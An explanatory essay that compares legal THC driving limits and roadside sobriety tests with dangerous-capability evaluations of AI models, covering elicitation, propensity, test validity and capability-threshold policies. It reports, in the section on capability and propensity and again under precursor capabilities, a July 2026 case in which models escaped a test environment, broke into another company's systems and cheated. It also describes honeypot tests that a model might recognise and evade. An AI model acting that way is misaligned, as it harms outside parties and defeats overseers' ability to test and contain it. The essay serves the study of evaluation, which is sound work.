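# Do dangerous-capability evaluations measure present risk or leftover traces of training?

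## What a limit, an effect and a dangerous capability are

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or producing a pathogen. Several companies that build the most advanced models have promised stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability that the company sets in advance. The test measures a property of the model, but any harm would also depend on people, equipment and opportunities outside it.

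Forensic toxicologists, who detect drugs and poisons for legal purposes, have dealt with a similar gap for decades. A laboratory can measure the concentration of a drug in a driver's blood, but the driver's impairment is what endangers other people on the road. For some drugs, including the well-studied case of cannabis, concentration does not reliably indicate impairment.

### Three legal approaches to drugs and driving

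An effect-based rule requires proof that the drug impaired the person's driving. Police supply that proof from how the car moved, how the driver behaved at the roadside and, in some countries, an examination by an officer specially trained to recognise drug use. A blood, urine or saliva sample then confirms that a drug was present. Spain and Italy use rules of this type, according to the Canadian Centre on Substance Use and Addiction's *Drug Per Se Laws* (2019).

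Under a zero-tolerance rule, driving with any detectable amount of the drug in the body is an offence. France, Sweden, Belgium and Portugal apply such rules to illegal drugs. The reasoning is that if the law forbids people to possess a substance, it may as well forbid them to drive after taking it. The Canadian Centre on Substance Use and Addiction objects that such rules stray from road safety into drug control, because they can catch people with very low residual levels who pose little risk.

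A per se limit makes it an offence to drive with a measured concentration of a substance above a set level. The prosecutor has to prove only that the person was driving and that the concentration was too high, not that the person was impaired. Canada has had a per se limit for alcohol since 1969, now 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres of blood. It has since added limits for delta-9-tetrahydrocannabinol (THC), the main intoxicating compound in cannabis, with a lesser offence beginning at 2 nanograms per millilitre of blood (ng/mL) and a more serious one at 5 ng/mL. Norway had an expert panel set limits for 20 substances, each at the concentration it judged about as impairing as 20 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood.

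Most places mix these approaches. Canada has an effect-based offence as well as limits, to cover drugs that have no limit, combinations of drugs, and drivers who are impaired by a small amount. In the United States, *Drug Impaired Driving*, a summary from the association of state highway safety offices (GHSA), listed 14 states with zero tolerance for THC and four with per se limits in mid-2025. In ten of the 14, zero tolerance also covers metabolites, the substances produced when the body breaks down THC. Colorado law allows a court to infer impairment from a THC reading but does not require it to.

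### Why alcohol suits a limit and THC does not

A per se limit makes sense where a drug's concentration can serve as a proxy for impairment, as it can for alcohol. *Cannabis and Driving* (Pearlson, Stevens and D'Souza, 2021) explains that alcohol dissolves in water and the human body is mostly water, so a drink spreads quickly and evenly through the tissues. A blood or breath sample therefore reflects the amount in the brain, where intoxication happens.

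Impairment rises and falls with the concentration of alcohol in the blood, so its timing is just as predictable. Blood alcohol generally peaks within about 20 minutes of the last drink, according to *Marijuana-Impaired Driving*, a report to the US Congress (Compton, 2017). The liver then removes it at a nearly constant rate, about 0.015 percentage points an hour for the average person. Someone who peaks at 0.16% still has a trace left ten hours later (0.16 − 10 × 0.015 = 0.01).

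Even for alcohol, the level in the blood doesn't exactly predict the effect. *The enzymatic analysis of alcohol (ethanol) in serum and plasma* reproduces a widely used scale of drunkenness that puts "euphoria" at 0.3 to 1.2 grams per litre of blood and "excitement" at 0.9 to 2.5. A person at 1.0 might therefore be in either stage, and people with a high tolerance may show few signs of drunkenness. The Canadian limit is still justified because, at that level, alcohol considerably impairs driving skills in virtually everyone.

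THC dissolves in fat, and almost nothing in the account of alcohol applies to it. When a person smokes cannabis, THC in the blood peaks about 3 to 10 minutes after the last inhalation. Within half an hour it drops to a low plateau as the drug moves into the brain and other organs, while intoxication is still building. Pearlson and colleagues put the worst driving impairment at 20 to 40 minutes after inhalation. Compton describes an experiment in which performance was worst at 90 minutes, when the blood level had fallen by more than 80% from its peak. The figures disagree, perhaps because doses and tasks vary so much between studies, but in both cases impairment increases while the blood level falls. Impairment then fades over five or six hours, with little relation to the level in the blood. When cannabis is eaten, THC takes about two hours to peak, and the liver turns part of it into a compound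 more intoxicating than THC itself.

THC also stays in the body because it settles in fat and seeps back into the blood, and frequent use builds up the store. *Cannabinoid Analgesia in Postoperative Pain Management* reports that THC has a half-life in the tissues of about seven days and that a single dose can take up to 30 days to clear. A reading of a few ng/mL may therefore come from someone who smoked within the past three hours and is slightly or moderately impaired, or from a regular user who has taken nothing recently and is sober. Delay makes the reading harder to interpret, since in US practice an average of 90 minutes passes between the police stop and the blood sample. The sober user's test correctly detects THC, but that THC is left over from an earlier intoxication. How well a THC limit can still distinguish impaired drivers from sober ones is disputed.

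### Four ways to test a model

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington research institute CSIS, defines a capability as dangerous when it weakens an obstacle on a plausible route to harm. An impressive skill is therefore not necessarily dangerous. Evaluators test for dangerous capabilities and related behaviour in four main formats. Harmless examples are enough to show how each format works.

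A question set is a list of questions with known answers, and the score is the share that the model gets right. One question might be why bread dough with too much salt rises slowly, with four explanations to choose from, including that salt draws water out of the yeast. Question sets are easy to run and repeat, and they mainly test knowledge.

In an agent task, the model gets tools and a goal and works through many steps without help. Testers might give it a small calendar program that shows the wrong weekday in leap years and ask it to fix the bug. They then run an automatic test to check whether the program works. The model needs both knowledge and the ability to notice its own errors and recover from them.

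A trial with human users measures what people achieve. Researchers might divide beginners at random into two groups, give one group an AI model and the other only the internet, and ask everyone to extract DNA from strawberries in a kitchen. The difference in success between the groups is the uplift, which is how much better people do the same task with the model than with other resources.

A staged behaviour test puts the model in a situation where it could misbehave and nobody seems to be watching. Suppose a model that books travel for an office finds that it could approve its own overspending by editing a shared file. The testers record whether it edits the file or asks for permission. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call such scenarios "honeypots". They caution that a honeypot can expose bad behaviour but cannot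 show that a model is well behaved, since a capable model may recognise the test and act differently elsewhere.

### Capability, propensity and risk

A staged test looks for what a model does unasked. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do. In safety research, propensity usually means how likely a model is to do something harmful of its own accord, but psychologists who study AI models use the word for any systematic tendency, such as caution or sociability.

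The two also differ mathematically, because more capability never lowers the chance of success on a task, whereas a tendency can be too strong or too weak. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A model with too strong a tendency to take risks chooses the 1% chance of $500, and one with too weak a tendency chooses the certain $10, even if both can calculate the averages.

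For capability, a standard formula from educational testing gives the probability of success as

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the item and a sets how steeply the curve climbs. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and it approaches certainty as ability grows. For a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves:

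P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and A rescales the curve so that its highest point is 1. Success is likely only when θ is between the lower limit b₁ and the upper limit b₂. For the gamble, suitable risk aversion runs from −3 to 1 on the paper's scale. As b₂ goes to infinity, the formula becomes the capability formula. In the paper's experiments, capability and propensity together predicted models' actions more accurately than either did alone, which is a reason not to use one as a substitute for the other.

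A capability is also different from a score. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. The gap between them depends largely on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of a class of memory errors on one security benchmark. When other researchers put different software around the same model, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. Success on a test shows that a model has the capability, but a model may also have it and fail because the testers did not find how to elicit it.

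The risk from a deployed model depends on its capabilities and also on its safeguards, the tools it can operate, the people who use it and the materials they can get. The CSIS primer describes a gate, the point at which some harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and a ladder of expertise, money and equipment leading to it. AI can add rungs to that ladder, but a model that explains uranium enrichment doesn't supply centrifuges, so it changes little for a person working alone at home and might change more for a state that already has a nuclear programme.

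An incident in July 2026 involved capability, propensity and containment. OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The models needed capability to find and exploit an unknown flaw. Using it to cheat, which nobody had asked them to do, showed propensity. They could reach an outside company only because their containment had a way out.

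### Dispositions and masks

Capabilities and propensities are both what philosophers call dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, and it is present even while nothing triggers it. A glass is disposed to shatter when struck, even if nothing ever strikes it. The blow is called the stimulus, and the shattering is called the manifestation. A model's capability manifests when someone asks for it competently, and its propensity manifests when an opportunity arises.

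On the simplest definition, an object is disposed to do something in certain conditions if and only if it would do it in those conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a well-known counterexample from the philosophers Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird. A fragile glass packed in foam does not break when struck, so by the simple definition it is no longer fragile, which seems wrong. It seems more natural to say that the glass is as fragile as ever and the foam masks its fragility. The foam interrupts the process that leads from a blow to a break without changing the glass, whereas toughening the glass with heat would change it.

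Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple definition. They say that the packed glass lacks the disposition to break when struck and has only the disposition to break when struck without its packing. Their critics answer that an identical glass outside the box is plainly fragile, and that packing a glass doesn't change the glass itself. The disagreement seems more than verbal when applied to an AI model that has dangerous knowledge and a filter to block its answers. The critics would call the model dangerous even with the filter on, while Choi and Gundersen would call the whole system safe as long as the filter stays on.

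### Validity, sensitivity and specificity

Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is said to measure. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that many tests of propensity fall short on construct validity because they don't separate a model's tendencies from its abilities or from its habit of refusing certain requests.

Criterion validity is the degree to which a test score predicts the real outcome it stands for. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on further questions from that set, as Barnett and Thiergart note, but real attacks are not drawn from the set. Pearlson and colleagues make the same point about roadside testing, where recent cannabis use may affect performance on a task that has no bearing on how well the person drives.

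A test's sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless cases it clears. A hypothetical test that flags 90 of 100 impaired drivers and 30 of 100 sober ones has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. It produces 10 false negatives (impaired drivers it misses) and 30 false positives (sober drivers it flags). Lowering the cut-off would flag more impaired drivers but also more sober ones. Compton gives a real example of weak specificity. The usual first laboratory screen for cannabis can react to metabolites when the sample contains no THC, so laboratories follow a positive result with a more exact test.

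Calculating both figures requires an independent way to find out who is impaired. Driving researchers can test volunteers in a simulator or on a closed road. AI evaluators have much less to check against, because severe harms are rare and nobody can responsibly release a model to find out whether it causes them.

### How the terms match

| Drugs and driving | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Drug concentration in the blood | Score on a test |
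| Impairment of driving | Harm that the model enables |
| Residual drug from earlier use | Knowledge or habits left by training |

These matches are loose, with at least two clear differences. Better elicitation can raise a model's score several times over, but a laboratory cannot raise a blood reading by trying harder. Residual THC also leaves the body by itself within weeks, while what training has left in a model stays until somebody removes it. Each of the three rows is a conjecture to be tested against the later evidence from laboratory trials, attempts to suppress knowledge and staged behaviour tests.

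## The dispute over cannabis limits and roadside tests

Supporters and critics of legal THC limits agree on most of the pharmacology. Both accept that cannabis can make people drive worse, and that the THC in a driver's blood is at best a rough guide to how much worse. But supporters want a rule that police can enforce with a laboratory result, while critics want prosecutors to prove in each case that the driver was impaired.

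### The case for a fixed limit

Supporters start from the success of the alcohol laws. Every US state makes it an offence to drive with 0.08% alcohol in the blood. The Heritage Foundation's *Liberalizing Marijuana Use and Improving Driving Safety* notes that these laws treat the driver as intoxicated "whether or not he was impaired as a matter of fact". DuPont, Logan and colleagues (2011), in *Drugged Driving Research*, a white paper for the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, cite strong evidence that the 0.08% limit works. They also cite a study of commercial drivers which found that alcohol was involved in their fatal crashes 23% less often after compulsory testing began in 1995. Larkin, DuPont and Madras (2018), in *The Need to Treat Driving Under the Influence of Drugs as Seriously*, credit 40 years of education, prevention and policing with a considerable fall in alcohol-related deaths,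 and they want drug-impaired driving taken just as seriously.

The alcohol limit has always been an approximate boundary between safe and unsafe drivers. Most of Europe uses 0.05%, and Sweden and Norway use 0.02%. DuPont and colleagues point out that many people drive significantly worse at levels below 0.08%. If an approximate limit has saved lives for alcohol, supporters of limits for other drugs can reasonably ask why those limits should be exact.

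Another argument for per se limits is that they remove the hardest step in prosecuting drugged drivers, which is proving impairment. Effect-based rules are hard to enforce, according to *Establishing legal limits for driving under the influence of marijuana*, because US states define impairment differently and have no standard way to assess it. Laboratory drug tests are slow and expensive, and police generally order them only when a driver's alcohol level is within the legal limit. Prosecutions for drugged driving are therefore rare compared with those for drunk driving.

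Easier convictions should also deter people. Research on drunk driving suggests that highly visible policing works by making drivers think they are likely to get caught. DuPont and colleagues expect the same for drugs, although they note that nobody had yet studied whether such policing reduces drug-related crashes.

But they don't defend any particular number for THC. They say that drug levels in the blood have no standard relationship to impairment, because people differ in tolerance and metabolism and because a drug's effects often outlast its peak in the blood. There are also far too many drugs, doses and combinations to study them all. They conclude that setting thresholds of impairment for illegal drugs "is not a viable option", and that the law should therefore forbid any detectable amount. As precedent, they cite the US rule that drivers under 21 may not drive after drinking any alcohol,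 which exists partly because people that age may not legally drink.

This argument accepts the critics' main factual claim but draws the opposite conclusion. Its weakness is that it depends on the drug being illegal. DuPont and colleagues recognised this and predicted that a state that legalised cannabis would probably not adopt zero tolerance for it.

Other supporters think a meaningful number is possible. A review quoted in Drug War Facts' *Driving and Substance Use* reports a consensus among experts that 7 to 10 ng/mL of THC in serum, the clear part of the blood, impairs people about as much as a blood alcohol level of 0.05%. Whole blood, which most laws refer to, contains about half as much THC as serum, so the equivalent range is roughly 3.5 to 5 ng/mL. The 5 ng/mL limit in several places is at the top of that range.

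There was little evidence that drug limits make roads safer when DuPont and colleagues called zero tolerance the best available practice, and they conceded that no study had shown that it worked. After Sweden adopted it, the police arrested many more drugged drivers, but drug use among the drivers they tested did not fall, possibly because so many offenders reoffended. *Per se drugged driving laws and traffic fatalities* (2015) still started from the premise that little was known about whether such laws worked, although 20 US states had passed them.

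The size of the problem also depends on the definition of drugged driving. DuPont and colleagues define it as driving with any measurable quantity of an illegal drug in the body. They report that 16.3% of weekend night-time drivers in a 2007 US survey tested positive for drugs, but that figure doesn't measure how many of them were impaired.

### The laws now in force

The United States had no nationwide THC limit as of May 2026. In 2025, Ohio had a limit of 2 ng/mL, and Illinois and Washington had limits of 5 ng/mL, according to Criminal Legal News. In *Per Se Driving Under the Influence of Cannabis Statutes*, Fitzgerald, Umlauf and colleagues (2025) count six states with per se limits and 12 with zero tolerance. The state highway safety offices count four with per se limits and 14 with zero tolerance. Both lists total 18 states, so they probably differ in how they classify two of them.

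Several states treat medical users differently. In Arizona, a court cannot convict a patient solely because of a THC concentration too low to cause impairment, according to *DUID and medical marijuana*, a list by the Marijuana Policy Project, which campaigns for legal cannabis. In Georgia, a person legally entitled to use a drug is guilty only if it makes them incapable of driving safely. Michigan's Supreme Court exempted patients from the state's zero-tolerance rule in 2013. The rule still applied to other users after voters legalised cannabis in 2018, according to Reason's *The Hunt for Stoned Drivers*, although the Marijuana Policy Project thinks the legalisation law may have overridden it. Two Michigan drivers with the same blood THC level and driving ability could therefore have received different verdicts because only one had a medical card.

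Norway has graded limits for some drugs, with heavier penalties at levels that its experts equate with 0.05% and 0.12% alcohol. *Roadside opioid testing of drivers using oral fluid* reports that Norway's three limits for morphine are 9, 24 and 61 ng/mL. The United Kingdom has a single morphine limit of 80 ng/mL, which is above Norway's highest, and its methadone limit is 500 ng/mL, compared with Norway's 25. Differences this large suggest that governments consider more than impairment when they set limits.

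The same work describes Spain as a zero-tolerance country, but the Canadian Centre on Substance Use and Addiction lists it as effect-based. Spain may well have both kinds of offence. Even zero tolerance needs a threshold, because laboratories can report only what their instruments reliably detect. Belgium's zero-tolerance rule, as DuPont and colleagues described it in 2011, applied from 2 ng/mL of THC, which is a per se limit in Ohio.

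### Sober drivers over the limit

Fitzgerald and colleagues tested how often regular users exceed these limits when sober. They recruited 190 people in San Diego who had used cannabis at least four times in the past month and told them to abstain for at least 48 hours. They then took blood and had the participants drive a simulator for 25 minutes. A composite score combined how much the car weaved in its lane, how much its speed varied, and how well the driver followed another car and handled a second task while driving.

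Participants said they had last used cannabis a median of three days earlier. Many were still over the limits, but the researchers found no significant difference in driving between those above and those below each one:

| Blood THC | Share of users at or above it | Drivers compared (above / below) | P value for the difference in driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ng/mL (the lowest level the laboratory could measure) | 43% | 79 / 108 | 0.40 |
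| 2 ng/mL | 24% | 44 / 143 | 0.36 |
| 5 ng/mL | 5.3% | 10 / 177 | 0.14 |

The P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if THC level had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

A law that also counts metabolites would catch even more of these people. The median level of THC-COOH, an inactive metabolite, was 3.25 ng/mL, so at least half the participants had it in their blood.

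The highest THC reading before smoking, 16.2 ng/mL, came from a 39-year-old woman who had used cannabis on 27 of the previous 30 days. She said she had abstained for two and a half days, and she drove slightly better than average. After she smoked in the laboratory, her level rose to 135 ng/mL and then fell to 16.5 within five hours. Before smoking, she was already at more than three times Washington's limit and had no obvious way of knowing it. Supporters value a fixed limit for its certainty, but drivers can't estimate their THC level as simply as they can estimate blood alcohol by counting drinks.

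One of the study's two main weaknesses is that the researchers relied largely on participants' word that they had abstained for 48 hours. They turned away anyone with more than 5 ng/mL of THC in their saliva, but they did not supervise people over the two days. As a check, they measured blood THC again about five hours later in the participants who had smoked a placebo. The typical level had not changed, whereas THC from a joint smoked that morning would have been falling. Someone who had smoked the previous evening might also show a steady level, so the check can't confirm the full 48 hours. That person would still be sober, since the effects of inhaled cannabis usually last three to five hours.

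Supervised studies also support the finding that THC lingers. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite a study of 21 people in a detoxification unit, where THC levels ranged from 1 to 13 ng/mL between 19 and 61 hours after admission. One patient stayed above 5 ng/mL for five days. In another study, after 30 daily users had spent a day in a secure research unit, none had more than 2.9 ng/mL. High residual levels therefore do occur, but how often depends heavily on who is sampled.

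The other weakness is that only ten people were at or above 5 ng/mL. With groups of ten and 177, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. The comparison at 2 ng/mL could detect a difference of about half a standard deviation. The results are therefore fairly good evidence against a large effect at 2 ng/mL, but much weaker evidence about 5 ng/mL.

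All the participants were regular users, so comparing them with one another might not show whether heavy use makes people worse drivers even when sober. Mastropietro, Rattigan and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term residual effects of smoked cannabis on simulated driving performance*, looked for such an effect in the same San Diego trial. Participants' cannabis use over the past six months was unrelated to how well they drove. The 18 heaviest users also drove about as well as 12 people who did not use cannabis, although a comparison of such small groups could miss a moderate difference.

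Earlier studies disagree on this question. Mastropietro and colleagues describe one in which 28 heavy users drove worse than 16 non-users after at least 12 hours without cannabis. The difference came mainly from people who had started before the age of 16, and it shrank when the researchers took impulsivity into account. In another study, users weaved less than non-users. There is little sign that leftover THC itself makes people drive badly.

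### Impaired drivers under the limit

A limit can also miss people who are unsafe. Arkell, Spindle and colleagues (2021), in *The failings of per se limits to detect cannabis-induced driving impairment*, tested 14 infrequent users in a simulator after they inhaled cannabis vapour. They counted someone as impaired if the standard deviation of the car's position in its lane, a measure of weaving, was over 2 centimetres higher than after a placebo. Half an hour after inhaling, every participant's THC level was over the equivalent of 5 ng/mL in whole blood, but 46% were not impaired by this definition. Three hours later, 57% were impaired, although the median THC level in their blood was only 1.0 ng/mL.

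Those percentages are rough because they come from only 14 people. A larger trial in Toronto also found that people can be impaired while below legal THC limits, this time with edible cannabis, according to AJMC's *Cannabis Edibles Impair Driving Below Legal THC Thresholds, Trial Finds* (2026). Bernard Le Foll and colleagues gave 40 adults, all at least weekly users, gummies containing 0, 2, 10 or 20 milligrams of THC on separate days. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew the dose. Participants drove a simulator 2, 5 and 24 hours later.

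The 20-milligram dose increased weaving by 3.3 centimetres and the 10-milligram dose by 2.0, while the 2-milligram dose had no clear effect. The highest dose also slowed reactions by about three hundredths of a second. *How Do Cannabis Edibles Affect Driving?* (Kuntz, 2026) gives 2.4 centimetres as the increase produced by a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, which is illegal in much of Europe. The highest dose therefore increased weaving more than that level of alcohol does, and the middle dose slightly less.

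Blood tests would have given little warning of these effects. THC typically peaked at 3.4 ng/mL after the highest dose and 1.6 ng/mL after the middle one, both below a 5 ng/mL limit. A 2 ng/mL limit would have caught a typical person at peak THC after the highest dose, but not after the middle one. By the next day almost all the effects had gone, though people who had taken the two higher doses still reached slightly higher top speeds.

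Lowering the limit to catch drivers like these would also catch more sober ones. A limit of 1.6 ng/mL, the typical peak after a 10-milligram gummy, would catch more than a quarter of regular users who had taken nothing for days.

### Why blood THC tracks driving in some trials

The same Toronto group found that when people smoked cannabis, their driving did get worse as blood THC rose. In *Potency-related effects of smoked cannabis on simulated driving performance*, Brands, Zaweel and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 35 adults who each smoked four kinds of cigarette on separate days: a placebo and cannabis with 6.25%, 12.5% and 22% THC. The participants drove a simulator 30 and 90 minutes after smoking. The strongest cigarette increased weaving by about 4 centimetres, close to the 4.3 centimetres that an earlier study measured at 0.08% blood alcohol. Across the trial, people with more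 THC in their blood weaved more, reacted more slowly and felt less willing to drive.

Average speed, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the trial's main measure, did not change. Some of the links with blood THC also disappeared once they accounted for the strength of the cigarette.

This result is compatible with the others because the researchers limited participants' earlier cannabis use and knew when they smoked. They asked participants to abstain for 72 hours and excluded one person who arrived with more than 2 ng/mL of THC. The average level before smoking was below 0.25 ng/mL, so nearly all the THC measured afterwards came from the cigarette smoked in the study. Under those conditions, a higher reading usually means a larger recent dose. A police officer at the roadside doesn't know when a driver last used cannabis, how they took it or how much was already stored in their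 body.

Even in this trial, the connection between THC level and driving weakened over time. After the strongest cigarette, average THC fell from 9.05 ng/mL at 30 minutes to 4.00 ng/mL at 90 minutes, which would have put the average participant below a 5 ng/mL limit. The effect on driving was similar at both times.

Edibles further weaken the link between THC levels and impairment. In the smoking trial, each extra ng/mL of THC was associated with about 0.24 centimetres more weaving. At that rate, the 3.4 ng/mL peak after a 20-milligram gummy would add about 0.8 centimetres, but the gummy added 3.3. Edible THC enters the blood slowly, and a THC measurement doesn't include the more intoxicating compound that the liver makes from it. By contrast, Fitzgerald's heaviest users had high THC levels but no measurable loss of driving skill.

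### Crash records

Simulators test how people drive under controlled conditions, but they don't measure how often people crash. Crash studies usually report an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a crash with and without the drug, so 1 means no difference. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite an odds ratio of 1.32 for collisions in general with cannabis, and 13 for fatal crashes with 0.08% alcohol. The gap is very large, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because they cover different types of crash.

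Studies disagree about whether cannabis raises drivers' crash risk. An American study of 3,000 crashes found no added risk from THC (an odds ratio of 1.0) after accounting for alcohol and for drivers' age, gender and race. A Canadian study found no statistically significant increase even at THC levels above 5 ng/mL, though it did find one for alcohol and for alcohol combined with cannabis. But the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Driving and Substance Use*, says that several reviews of many studies found a higher crash risk, and that in a few the risk at least doubled.

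Residual THC probably makes cannabis look safer than it is in these studies. Suppose that two thirds of drivers who test positive are sober and have normal odds of crashing, while the other third are intoxicated and have twice the normal odds. The group average would be about 1.33 times the normal odds, close to the published figure. These proportions are invented, but they show how the average could be modest even if the risk soon after use is substantial. Even so, the risk for intoxicated cannabis users would have to be many times higher than in this example to match that of drivers with a blood alcohol level of 0.08%.

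### Roadside tests of impairment

Critics of THC limits would rather courts looked at how the person was driving and behaving. The Marijuana Policy Project's *Zero Room for "Zero Tolerance"* argues for treating cannabis as most states treat prescription medicines, by requiring prosecutors to prove from all the evidence that the driver was impaired. The fairness of this approach depends on how well the police can recognise impairment.

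*Evaluation of Field Sobriety Tests for Identifying Drivers Under the Influence of Cannabis* (Marcotte, Umlauf and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 184 regular users from the San Diego trial. The researchers randomly assigned 121 of them to smoke cannabis and 63 to smoke a placebo. About 70 minutes later, police officers gave them the usual physical tests, such as walking heel to toe along a line, standing on one leg and touching finger to nose. The 11 officers were all instructors in drug recognition, the highest level of training in this field, and did not know who had smoked cannabis.

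The officers classed 81.0% of the THC group as impaired, but also 49.2% of the placebo group. They did even worse when the researchers compared their judgments with driving in the simulator. They correctly flagged 55 of the 68 people who drove badly (a sensitivity of 80.9%) but cleared only 40 of the 112 who drove normally (a specificity of 35.7%).

Some individual tests did help predict bad driving. People who swayed while standing on one leg, for instance, had markedly higher odds of driving badly. But many sober people are unsteady too. On the walking test, 56.5% of the placebo group made at least two errors, the usual cut-off for alcohol. Poor time estimation is supposed to be a sign of cannabis use, but people who had smoked THC were slightly better than the placebo group at estimating when 30 seconds had passed.

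The officers' expectations may have made the errors worse. They knew that some participants would receive THC, and for 128 people they classed as impaired, they recorded a guess about whether the person had received it. They guessed THC for 127 of them, so they apparently attributed almost every poor performance to the drug. Marcotte and colleagues suggest that one reason may be confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes.

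The officers also had less information than they would in a real case. They had not seen the participants drive, did not interview them and left out an eye-movement test that is standard for alcohol. A full examination by a drug recognition officer has 12 steps and might be more accurate. The simulator is also an imperfect standard, and Marcotte and colleagues say that nobody has a definitive measure of driving impairment. *Effects of prescribed medical cannabis and alcohol on real-world driving performance (CAN-TRACK)* describes a planned Australian trial that should come closer to one. Patients will drive real cars on closed tracks before and after taking their medicine, and a separate comparison group will drive with 0.05% alcohol.

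With edibles, the tests made the opposite error and missed impairment. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University gave volunteers brownies containing 10 or 25 milligrams of THC, alcoholic drinks, or both, with placebo versions of each. Twenty-five people completed all seven sessions. Cannabis and alcohol together impaired driving more, and for longer, than either alone, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *New Research Shows Risks of Combining Cannabis Edibles and Alcohol* (2026). Yet the standard sobriety tests detected intoxication only when people had a breath alcohol concentration of 0.08%. Cannabis did not worsen the scores, even at 25 milligrams, which is more than the 20 milligrams that impaired drivers in Toronto.

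This is partly because researchers originally validated the tests against blood alcohol levels rather than directly against driving. The tests therefore work best for signs of drunkenness, such as poor balance, but a person who has eaten cannabis may stand steadily and still drift across a lane.

### Combining the two kinds of evidence

Fitzgerald and colleagues think the best available approach is to combine police observation with a blood test. Their data and Marcotte's, which come from the same trial, allow a rough estimate of how much that would help. The officers wrongly failed 49.2% of the placebo group, and 24% of regular users had at least 2 ng/mL of THC in their blood before smoking anything. Placebo participants who failed the officers' tests had about the same THC levels as those who passed, so the two errors seem to be independent. If they are, about 12% of sober regular users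 would fail both the officers' tests and a blood test with a 2 ng/mL limit (0.492 × 0.24), compared with 49% for the officers' tests alone. With a 5 ng/mL limit the figure would be under 3%, and with zero tolerance about 21%.

But requiring both results would let a larger number of dangerous drivers go. Someone who has eaten a 10-milligram gummy could pass both the blood test and the walking test and still weave almost as much as a driver with 0.05% alcohol. Canada therefore keeps an effect-based offence alongside its limits, but that offence only helps if an officer can recognise the impairment.

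Better laboratory equipment would not solve the problem, because a precisely measured concentration can still be a poor proxy for the effect that matters. Fitzgerald's laboratory could measure THC at 0.5 ng/mL to within 20%, but the result was little help in predicting how a regular user would drive. Watching someone balance and follow instructions is more relevant to driving, but the officers who did this still misjudged most of the people who drove normally.

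## The case for acting on a capability threshold

People who write and defend capability thresholds want a developer to act on what its model can do, or might be able to do, before anyone has done harm with it. They want this because AI developers have no equivalent of the roadside stop, where police can observe a driver before anyone gets hurt, for the harms that worry developers most, such as an engineered epidemic.

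In that respect a capability threshold resembles a per se limit, but the strictest version of the threshold view reverses the burden of proof. A prosecutor has to show that the driver was over the limit, whereas a developer has to show that its model is under the threshold and must add safeguards if it can't.

### From a threat to a safeguard

The procedure begins with a threat model, which describes who might use AI to cause severe harm and how. The developer uses it to set a threshold, the level of ability at which a model would make that harm much more likely. Testing that ability directly would often be dangerous or illegal, so evaluators design proxy tasks that are easier or safer but draw on the same skills. They then try to elicit the model's best performance. Managers weigh the results with other evidence and decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards, such as filters on its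 answers or tighter security around its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a second version of the procedure for models that don't exist yet. Evaluators look for precursor capabilities, simpler abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. If a model shows a precursor, the developer stops until it has adequate precautions. Developers need this early warning because some risks start before release. Thieves could steal a model's weights, or the model could break out of its test environment, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

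### The frameworks in force in late 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It has four thresholds:

| Area | Ability that would cross the threshold | Anthropic's planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical and biological weapon | Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use one | Maintain its "ASL-3" protections, which include filters, checks on trusted users and security controls |
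| New types of chemical and biological weapon | Replacing the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses |
| Sabotage by a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend | Having enough access, autonomy and cunning that it could plausibly make a global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the model's capabilities, propensities and monitoring |
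| Automated research | Replacing all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Log and monitor all critical AI development, and pursue ambitious security research |

These thresholds are described in words, and applying them takes far more judgment than comparing a blood reading with 5 ng/mL. Anthropic's own experts draft the risk assessment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated safety official, then decide whether it is adequate.

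The policy was originally more binding. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It says it can't commit to following those recommendations alone, because if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

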